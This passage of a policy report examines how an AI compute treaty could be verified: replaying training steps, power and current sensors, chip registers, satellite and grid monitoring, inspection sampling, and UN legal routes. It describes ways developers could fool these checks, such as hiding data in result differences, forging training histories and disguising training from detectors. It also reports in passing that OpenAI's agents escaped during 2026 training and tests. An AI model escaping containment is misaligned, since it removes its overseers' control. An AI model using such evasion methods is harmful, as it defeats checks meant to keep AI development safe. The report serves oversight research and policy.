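Some information could also leak through a model's ordinary answers. Inspectors who repeat an AI calculation often get a slightly different result, so they have to accept small differences, and a developer could hide data in those differences. The designers estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would fix this. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does so for one of its large models,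 apparently with little loss of speed.

### Repeating part of the run

A log proves that the developer has not changed its account of the training, but that account might have been false from the start. To test it, inspectors can repeat parts of the training. They would take an intermediate version of the model from, say, day 40, train it for one more minute with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next version in the log.

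The check would have to run on a computing cluster that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors' side supplies and guards the machines so that it can trust the result. The developer controls the room, its cables and anyone leaving it, so that nothing gets out except the agreed answer, which could be as short as "match" or "no match".

The cluster could be much smaller than the data centre it checks. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 100 minutes to repeat one minute of work by a data centre with 100,000. If 5 per cent of the declared run was false, checking 60 randomly chosen minutes would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it and take about 100 hours. Checking 60 randomly chosen hours would give the same chance but take 250 days. Short samples take much less time to check, but they require the developer to save the model more often, which takes a lot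 of storage.

A developer might also be able to construct a false history that survives such a test. Baker and colleagues list detecting these forgeries as an unsolved research problem. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The American and Soviet governments faced a similar problem when they had to agree on equipment that neither could rig.

### Adding up the compute

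Even if every sample matched, the developer might also have used the chips for undeclared work, so the inspectors would compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s that never had to wait for data could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer declared 3.5 × 10²⁶. A gap of that size is normal because chips spend a lot of time waiting, but undeclared work could also account for part of it.

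A power meter looks like a good way to settle the matter, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The meter shows only a total, which is the sum of three parts:

energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead.

The "cost" here is the energy per operation, and it isn't fixed. For one common number format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly depending on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. If the declared work really cost 1.10 and the inspectors had to allow for 2.19, the developer could spend the difference on something else. The meter can't rule out hidden work up to

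(declared operations × range of their cost + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation.

The least energy-intensive hidden operation used about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could mask roughly two hidden ones (1.09 ÷ 0.51). The chip also needs free time to run them. Given both limits, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for the declared kind of work. This can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than others. The figure is a theoretical worst case, but in a real test the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without changing the total energy.

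By repeating the declared work, inspectors would learn what resources it really needs. That lowers the worst case to 0.34, but only if they also know the clock speed at which the developer's chip was running, which no method that is ready for use can measure. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays at about 1. It falls to 0.059 with several more restrictions, including an assumption that any hidden work resembles the two AI workloads that the researchers measured.

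The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the treaty. If the figure of 0.059 applied to all 100,000 chips, the developer could hide about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but a twentieth of a 10²⁷ FLOP limit. This is a rough illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and have no formula for a whole data centre.

### Recognising permitted work

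Operators of most AI data centres would probably declare that they only run finished models for customers. At these sites, inspectors would have the easier task of checking whether the chips were doing any training at all.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded its electric current for 23.4 hours. He then trained a detector only on recordings of permitted activity, in which the chip read prompts, generated answers or sat idle. The detector raises an alarm when the current doesn't resemble those recordings, so it does not need examples of cheating.

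On that chip, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

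The false-alarm result is limited because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. On a busy chip, the true rate could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even at one every 8.8 hours per chip, a site with sensors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on thousands of chips at once, as a large training run would cause, but Kimpson has not tested that.

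The model in the experiment had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to beat the detector, as a real cheat would. Kimpson cites an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, whose detector identified training 98 per cent of the time, but only 43 per cent of the time when the training was disguised in a way it had not learned to recognise. Kimpson's experiment did not include that disguise.

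The method also depends on an honest reference recording, which the inspectors have to make on the developer's own chips. If they leave out a permitted activity, they will usually notice because the detector will raise constant alarms. But if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a sample warhead, where the hard part is proving that the sample is real. He recommends supervising the recordings, spreading them over several days, and sometimes running known training to see whether the alarm goes off.

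An alarm doesn't prove that anyone broke the treaty. Kimpson's detector also raised an almost continuous alarm while the chip ran test programs unrelated to AI, because those programs were not part of the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in stages. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown of the chips only if doubts remained.

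### One meter for the whole building

Putting a sensor on every chip would take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply can detect training. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. When a data centre serves customers, requests arrive at random and its power use usually has no steady rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts over time, so the paper uses a method from sonar that can follow a changing signal.

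In simulations, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of the eight kinds of disguise the researchers tried regularly evaded it. Even then, a full day of readings exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. Longer monitoring would not have caught most of the others.

In a small experiment, however, the most effective way of disguising a training run increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent. At that rate, a developer with a fixed number of chips would need 193 days to finish a 100-day run, which would give whistleblowers and spies more time to discover it.

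These results are promising for such a simple device, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Equipment that smooths a building's power supply could hide the rhythm, and an operator might install it for innocent reasons. Some permitted work also has a regular rhythm and could cause a false alarm.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making forbidden training impractical instead of detecting it. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry answers to customers, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange in a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The method would not work for the declared American run, which needs all its chips to work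 together.

### Is a permitted model safe?

If the American run passes every check, the Chinese inspectors can be fairly confident that the developer trained the model it declared, using the declared amount of compute. They still won't know whether the model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a developer kept a rule is separate from showing that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, a model trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP might still help someone make a biological weapon.

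The treaty could also require safety tests. Inspectors could run them on the jointly trusted cluster and learn only whether the model passed. AI auditors might eventually work better than a fixed set of questions because they could follow up on suspicious answers, and inspectors could erase the auditors' memory afterwards to protect the developer's secrets. But a pass would be only as informative as the test. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of testing models was so young that many important properties might remain impossible to verify, even with perfect security.

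Compliance checks would miss incidents like the intrusions of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and tests that the company had chosen to run. OpenAI could have declared all of that work truthfully, and every sample the inspectors repeated would have matched. A sealed log could have given investigators a reliable record of what the agents sent out, but only afterwards.

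## Can undeclared computing capacity be found?

Inspectors could confirm every detail of the declared American run and still miss an undeclared second data centre. To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP there, the developer would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 80,000 for a year, at the efficiency assumed earlier. Inspectors can look for the chips in sales records, the building in satellite images, or its power use in electricity data.

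### Counting the chips

One way to look for hidden data centres is to list all the AI chips ever sold and work out who has them, since the chips in a hidden data centre must have come from a manufacturer. Epoch AI attempts this with public information, estimating total sales from manufacturers' financial reports, analysts' figures and press coverage, then using similar sources to divide the chips among buyers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, counted as H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. Buyers in China have about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller and unknown owners elsewhere have about 3.4 million.

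Most of those 3.4 million chips probably do ordinary work. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that want their own machines among the likely owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would still leave about a million chips unexplained, which is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days.

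The accounts are also too imprecise to reveal cheating on their own. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated the holdings of the smaller and unknown owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total. A gap between the chips sold and the chips running doesn't necessarily mean that any are hidden, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes six months or three. The accounts also record who owns the chips but not where they are, so they can't show which country a company's chips are in.

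Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases involving nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were diverted towards China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at about 660,000, or 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases cover between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, a guess based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be just enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if they were all gathered together, though dealers have sold many of the smuggled chips in small batches.

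Investigators often discover missing chips by comparing records that should agree. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company on Malaysia's list, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing processors reached China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar mismatch between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A sixfold difference justifies further questions, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

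A treaty could give inspectors much better records than these. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and several data centres can work together as one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only at the start if they counted the existing chips when a state joined and tracked every new one.

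That first count would be the difficult part. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. Newer chips could help because their location could be checked. A server at a known location would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply would show that the chip was nearby. The check would fail if someone extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then answer in its place.

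### Looking from above

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are much less useful for finding smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base this figure on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses in one small study are too few to establish the smallest size satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or the better equipment of intelligence agencies, might reveal smaller sites.

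Large data centres need unusual cooling equipment, which is another reason to expect a limit of about this size. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into 2,000 square metres, but it may have a row of cooling towers that would normally serve a much bigger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

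The largest sites have many other visible features. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report that focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, describes rows of backup generators, electrical substations and cooling towers with large circular fans. A similar building surrounded by lorries and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse. The report found that companies' announcements did not always match what was visible at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee.

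Finding a data centre does not show what is in it. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists report concedes that pictures cannot show the chips inside a building, but argues that they still allow a rough estimate of a site's capacity and an independent check on construction. That may be enough for an inspectorate to justify a visit. It would have many sites to consider. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

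Analysts also rarely search without leads. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media, then studies them using satellite pictures and building permits. This has worked well for sites whose owners are fairly open. In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent. But only three of those 86 are in China, as Globaïa's *The Build-out* notes, because so little about Chinese sites can be confirmed from public sources. The method therefore works poorly in China, one of the two countries where it matters most.

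Governments have spies and better satellites, so they can probably do more than these researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten still think nobody could entirely rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### Following the electricity

Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites, at least where inspectors can trust the country's meters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines sites with as few as 16 H100s, about the size at which one draft treaty would start to require registration. The servers would use about 16 kilowatts, and cooling would bring the total to about 26. That is as much as 20 average American households use, and the site would draw it day and night.

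A data centre's steady power use is unusual, because most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, Parshall found only six whose power use was nearly constant in a typical month. A small data centre that looked like an ordinary office from the air would therefore stand out if it had its own electricity meter.

Electricity companies already find loads smaller than that of the 16-chip site. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who might be growing cannabis, and by 2023 its threshold was reportedly about 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what the site would use. The practice led to a lawsuit. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility there installed smart meters and later compared the power entering parts of its network with the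 amount customers' meters recorded. It says the smart meters cut theft by more than 80 per cent.

Koopmanschap and Barten had been more pessimistic about electricity data a few months earlier. They thought that even a steady load of 100 kilowatts would blend in with the many commercial customers running refrigerators or other equipment around the clock. Parshall has better evidence, having measured how rare such customers are. But the result is more useful to a government policing its own companies than to a foreign rival looking for hidden sites. Parshall assumes that the meters are honest and leaves aside sites that generate their own power. If a government were hiding a site, foreign inspectors could hardly rely on readings from that country's power company.

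More frequent measurements from the grid would also let inspectors look for the rhythmic power use of AI training, as Kimpson and colleagues did with a meter on a single building. The method worked on some recordings from real networks in Parshall's tests, but false alarms would be a serious problem on a national scale. One false alarm a day on each of America's 200,000 local power lines would add up to about 6 million a month.

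Electricity data would also not reliably expose a small computing site that shared a meter with a large factory or office complex. To find such sites, inspectors would have to visit some of these larger premises, choosing them at random unless they had a tip-off.

### How many places would inspectors have to visit?

Suppose that 100,000 premises could each contain a hidden site, and that h of them do. Inspectors visit n of the premises, chosen at random, and always recognise a hidden site when they reach one. Their chance of finding at least one is about

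1 − (1 − n / 100,000)ʰ.

The number of visits they need for a 95 per cent chance depends heavily on h.

| Hidden sites | Random visits needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

A few thousand samples were enough to check a developer's log because a useful fraud would leave many false records. Random visits work equally well when there are many hidden sites. Spreading training over many small sites makes each one harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Each site also needs electricians, technicians and a landlord, any of whom might reveal it. A single hidden site is nearly impossible to find by chance, so inspectors would have to rely on satellites, sales records or informants.

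Inspectors would sometimes visit a hidden site and fail to recognise it. If each such visit had only a 50 per cent chance of exposing the site, they would need twice as many visits to find one site when 100 or 10 were hidden. If only one were hidden, they would need about 440,000 visits, because they would have to work through the whole list more than four times. Even that figure is optimistic, because a site that fooled inspectors once would probably fool them again.

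Good leads would help more than extra inspectors. If sales records or a whistleblower narrowed the list to 1,000 premises that included the single hidden site, 950 visits would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding it, provided they recognised it when they saw it.

Parshall applies the same reasoning to the whole United States, with the aim of finding at least one hidden site within two years. Inspectors who did not know the size of the sites would need about 800 visits a year to catch a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 6,700 for one of 10²⁶ and 40,000 for one of 10²⁵. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. By the standards of ordinary regulation, checking for runs of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be a modest job, but checking at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be a very large one. These figures again assume that no visit fails.

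The inspectors may not need to be 95 per cent certain. Parshall cites a standard result from the theory of inspections, that a rational party cheats only if

chance of detection < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, inspectors need a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. A government that hoped for a lasting lead might see the gain as so much larger than the penalty that inspections alone would not deter it. Raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 1.4 times as many visits.

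### Better algorithms shrink the target

Inspectors need to be able to detect smaller and smaller amounts of hidden computing power, because developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations, and so with fewer chips or in less time. Researchers keep making this possible by designing models that learn more from each training example and by removing repetitive or useless data.

The table applies the range Barnett cites, a factor of 3 to 60 a year, to a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today, assuming the training run stays the same length.

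| H100s needed | Best chance of finding the site | Time to get there at 3× a year | Time to get there at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Satellites, near their lower limit | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | Electricity data, sales records, informants | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 | Electricity data, if the meters are honest | 8 years | 2.1 years |

Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Parshall calculates that some newer models could match the computing power of 16 H100s on 15 to 18 kilowatts, including cooling, instead of 26. That load would still be noticeable, but more of the surrounding buildings would have a similar one.

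A treaty limit fixed at 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to check, but it would allow developers to build increasingly dangerous models. If the treaty kept lowering the limit, inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. They would know the locations of declared data centres and chip factories, but not of hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will become impossible before the other parts of verification do.

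The research restrictions that Barnett proposes to slow this decline could also let a cheat use fewer chips, because they would make longer training runs worthwhile. When methods and chips improve quickly, a very long run isn't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better tools will finish first. At recent rates of progress, Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed progress enough, that limit would rise to about two years. Inspectors would then also have two years to find the chips, which is why Parshall uses that deadline.

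### Is the window for monitoring closing?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. They cannot undo the discovery of a better algorithm, and they would find it very hard to collect chips that have spread to thousands of small owners. The problem would get worse if AI models learned to do AI research, because rules for human researchers would then have little effect. In the extreme case, where someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, monitoring data centres would be pointless.

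Barnett also thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell before training exactly what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they are sure they need to. Without obliging anyone to stop training, they could locate existing chip stockpiles, require location checks in new chips, and fund research into monitoring, and the United States and China could tell each other where their major data centres are.

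Two trends are making the leading developers easier to watch. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also reports that the record for data centre power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which makes the largest sites harder to miss. These trends do less to address Barnett's worry about everyone else, because a secret training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total that is. The 29 per cent that the five companies do not own is still nearly 6 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

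Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they had enough political will and the monitored states took part. Physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. For example, an inspector who may enter any building does not need a satellite that can see through its roof. This is a strong argument that the problem is not technically hopeless, but verification would then depend on access that neither the United States nor China has offered. Scher and Thiergart also list progress in algorithms among the main difficulties.

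How urgent this is depends on how fast the compute requirement is falling, which nobody has measured well. The case for starting early is strongest for tracking chips, because each month of delay adds to the number that inspectors would have to trace later. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google, about a tenth of the 20.2 million in the earlier count. A register could record such chips as they left the factory, but opening it in 2030 rather than 2027 would leave inspectors with three more years of sales, resales and smuggling to reconstruct.

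## What legal powers would a UN monitoring agency need, and how could it get them?

A chip register works only if companies must report to it, and inspectors can enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia only if the law there allows it. States could create a UN monitoring agency through a General Assembly vote, a Security Council order or a new treaty, and the agency's powers would differ greatly depending on which route they chose.

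### A vote of the General Assembly

The General Assembly can create a body by majority vote, as it did with the scientific panel on AI, and can charge member states for the cost. But outside the UN's own affairs, its resolutions are only recommendations, so the United States would be free to refuse if the Assembly asked it to admit inspectors.

A body created by the General Assembly can still do some work without access. In December 2016, after Russian vetoes blocked action in the Security Council, the Assembly voted 105 to 15 to set up an office that would collect evidence of crimes in Syria. Assad's government refused to let the staff in, so they relied on witnesses abroad and on documents and videos from activists. The head of the office first visited Damascus eight years later, after Assad fell.

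A similar office for AI could keep a public database of data centres and receive reports from whistleblowers. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, proposes a light agency of roughly this kind, which would gather evidence, support common tests and help governments to regulate, but would not license every model. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want governments to use the Dialogue to prepare a shared framework for testing frontier models. They describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", so governments would have to agree on any binding text elsewhere.

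The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations over the objections of powerful states, as it did with the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it cannot make those states join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories to that treaty, none of which has nuclear weapons. A ban on frontier training could easily end up with support mainly from states that have no frontier developers.

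### An order from the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can give orders that bind every member state once it has found a threat to international peace. It used this power in April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. As a condition of the ceasefire, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did, and gave the nuclear part of the job to the IAEA. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, fly over it, install cameras, question officials and destroy the weapons they found.

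Iraq obstructed UNSCOM for years. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return. Iraq let in a successor commission, UNMOVIC, in November 2002 under threat of invasion. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American search teams found no stockpiles either.

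UNSCOM had such strong powers because Iraq had just lost a war and no permanent member of the Security Council wanted to protect it. The Council could not impose inspectors on the United States or China, because both have a veto. It might impose them on a smaller state that hosted forbidden training, if both countries wanted it to.

The Council can also make rules that bind every state. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every state to register its large data centres, which would be much faster than getting nearly 200 governments to ratify a treaty. But the permanent members would have to not veto a rule that also bound them, and the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has no inspectors.

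### How the nuclear agency got its powers

The IAEA and the OPCW are both based on treaties. They are "UN agencies" only in a loose sense, because each has its own members, governing board and budget, and is linked to the UN by an agreement.

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the General Assembly in December 1953. Its historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that building such a regime is also a way to claim leadership in the field. The United States first negotiated with seven friendly countries, most of which had uranium or nuclear expertise, then brought in the Soviet Union, India and two others in 1956. That October, 81 countries approved the agency's statute, and the agency came into being in July 1957, according to RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies. The statute needed only 18 ratifications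 to take effect, including three from a named list of five nuclear powers. The test-ban treaty has much stricter ratification requirements and is still not in force.

The IAEA did not yet have the right to inspect most countries' nuclear plants in 1957. Its powers now depend on a chain of five steps:

1. The statute creates the agency and its board, but joining does not oblige a state to open its plants.
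2. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, which says what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. The NPT, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to sign one.
3. Inspectors check the declarations and report problems to the agency's director general.
4. The board, made up of 35 governments, decides whether the state has broken its agreement. A simple majority is enough and nobody has a veto. The finding against Iran in June 2025 passed by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against it.
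5. The board reports the breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

Getting from discovery to sanctions can take years. Iran's secret facilities came to light in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not find a breach until September 2005. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. European governments used some of that time to negotiate a temporary halt to enrichment. Over the same four years, an AI developer could have finished fifteen 100-day training runs, one after another.

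The Chemical Weapons Convention has fewer steps, because one treaty bans the weapons, creates the OPCW and sets out the inspectors' rights. A state accepts all three when it joins. An AI treaty should probably copy that approach, since separate agreements with each state would add years.

Ratification could still take a long time. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 but rejected the test-ban treaty two years later.

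Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a UN member, and China would object to its signing a treaty as a state. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a three-way agreement that includes the United States, and an AI agency could use the same arrangement.

### Six powers

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement. The table compares the powers in their draft with existing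 practice.

| Power | Existing practice | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Required declarations | OPCW members declare their chemical weapons and relevant plants | States list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, and update the list every 90 days |
| Access to private sites | OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants | Inspectors may be present continuously |
| Sensors | The IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors | Cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic |
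| Challenge inspections | OPCW inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year per country, if the United States and China both agree |
| Protection of whistleblowers | No protection in the nuclear treaties | Ban on retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families |
| Finding of breach | Majority vote of the IAEA's board | The United States and China must both agree |

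The first three powers would let the agency check declared data centres. If inspectors cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the draft requires the site to switch them off. Challenge inspections and whistleblowers would help the agency find undeclared data centres.

The draft is weakest on the last power. The agency's governing council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of one of its own suspected sites, or a finding that it had cheated. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the agency's data, so that each can reach its own conclusions. That might satisfy the two governments, but other countries would get no neutral verdict on whether either had cheated.

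*Article III* of a related draft treaty, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, would create a 15-member council. The Security Council's five permanent members would always have seats, and the parties to the treaty would elect the other ten, with one vote each. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so no single state could block one. The two leading powers would be less willing to join on those terms.

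A compromise could draw on existing agencies. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology but gives them no veto. Since 2020, OPCW investigators have published reports naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and they did not need the council's approval. An AI agency's inspectors could likewise publish their findings while governments voted only on how to respond, so the evidence would be public even if China blocked a penalty.

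### Changing national law

A treaty binds states, but companies own most of the data centres. National laws would have to require these companies to file declarations, admit inspectors and accept sensors, with penalties for refusal.

A state can weaken an inspection right in the law that puts it into effect, as the United States did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 1998 implementing law requires a warrant if a site's owner refuses to let inspectors in. It also allows the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI law had the same exception, a president could close the most advanced data centres to inspectors.

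Export controls would also complicate inspections. Under the American rule on "deemed exports", a company may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. An engineer who explained a chip cluster to a Chinese inspector might break that rule, so Congress or the Commerce Department would have to exempt inspectors.

China would have to change its laws too. Its Data Security Law restricts the transfer of data to foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies, and since 2023 its counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security. A Chinese engineer could hardly risk answering an inspector's questions without an explicit exemption.

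To protect whistleblowers, Scher and colleagues propose voiding any contract that forbids employees to report violations and obliging states to offer informants asylum and safe passage. They think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment to cover these informants. They are less sure about paying informants, because governments might see rewards as bribes for betraying one's country.

Smaller host states could move faster. Malaysia, for example, could make accepting inspections a condition of a data centre's operating licence. Chip sellers could also write inspection rights into their contracts, which would give an agency some access before every parliament had legislated.

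### What the draft treaties would limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals from 2025 that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One is the MIRI draft, and the others come from a team led by Ananthi Al Ramiah, a team led by Andrea Miotti, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The third column shows how long the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would take to reach each limit.

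| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | Time with 100,000 H100s | Lighter rules below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | Approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3 days | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 290 days | Licence above 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 290 days | Licence above 10²⁵ |

Both proposals set a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but they cap computing speed at different levels. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10¹⁹ operations a second, about what 10,000 H100s can reach. A developer running constantly at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so the same run could take less than four months.

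MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would prohibit training that the EU only regulates. Gomes notes that the EU also uses 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's draft would not recall these models, but would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

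Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and better methods will reduce the amount needed. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which forced its members to scrap warships they already had, as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice. But a lower limit means far more inspections. MIRI's agency would have to approve runs above 10²² FLOP, and 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week.

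The MIRI draft would also prohibit research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. In the United States, this could conflict with constitutional protections for free speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a ban was lawful.

### From two states to an agency

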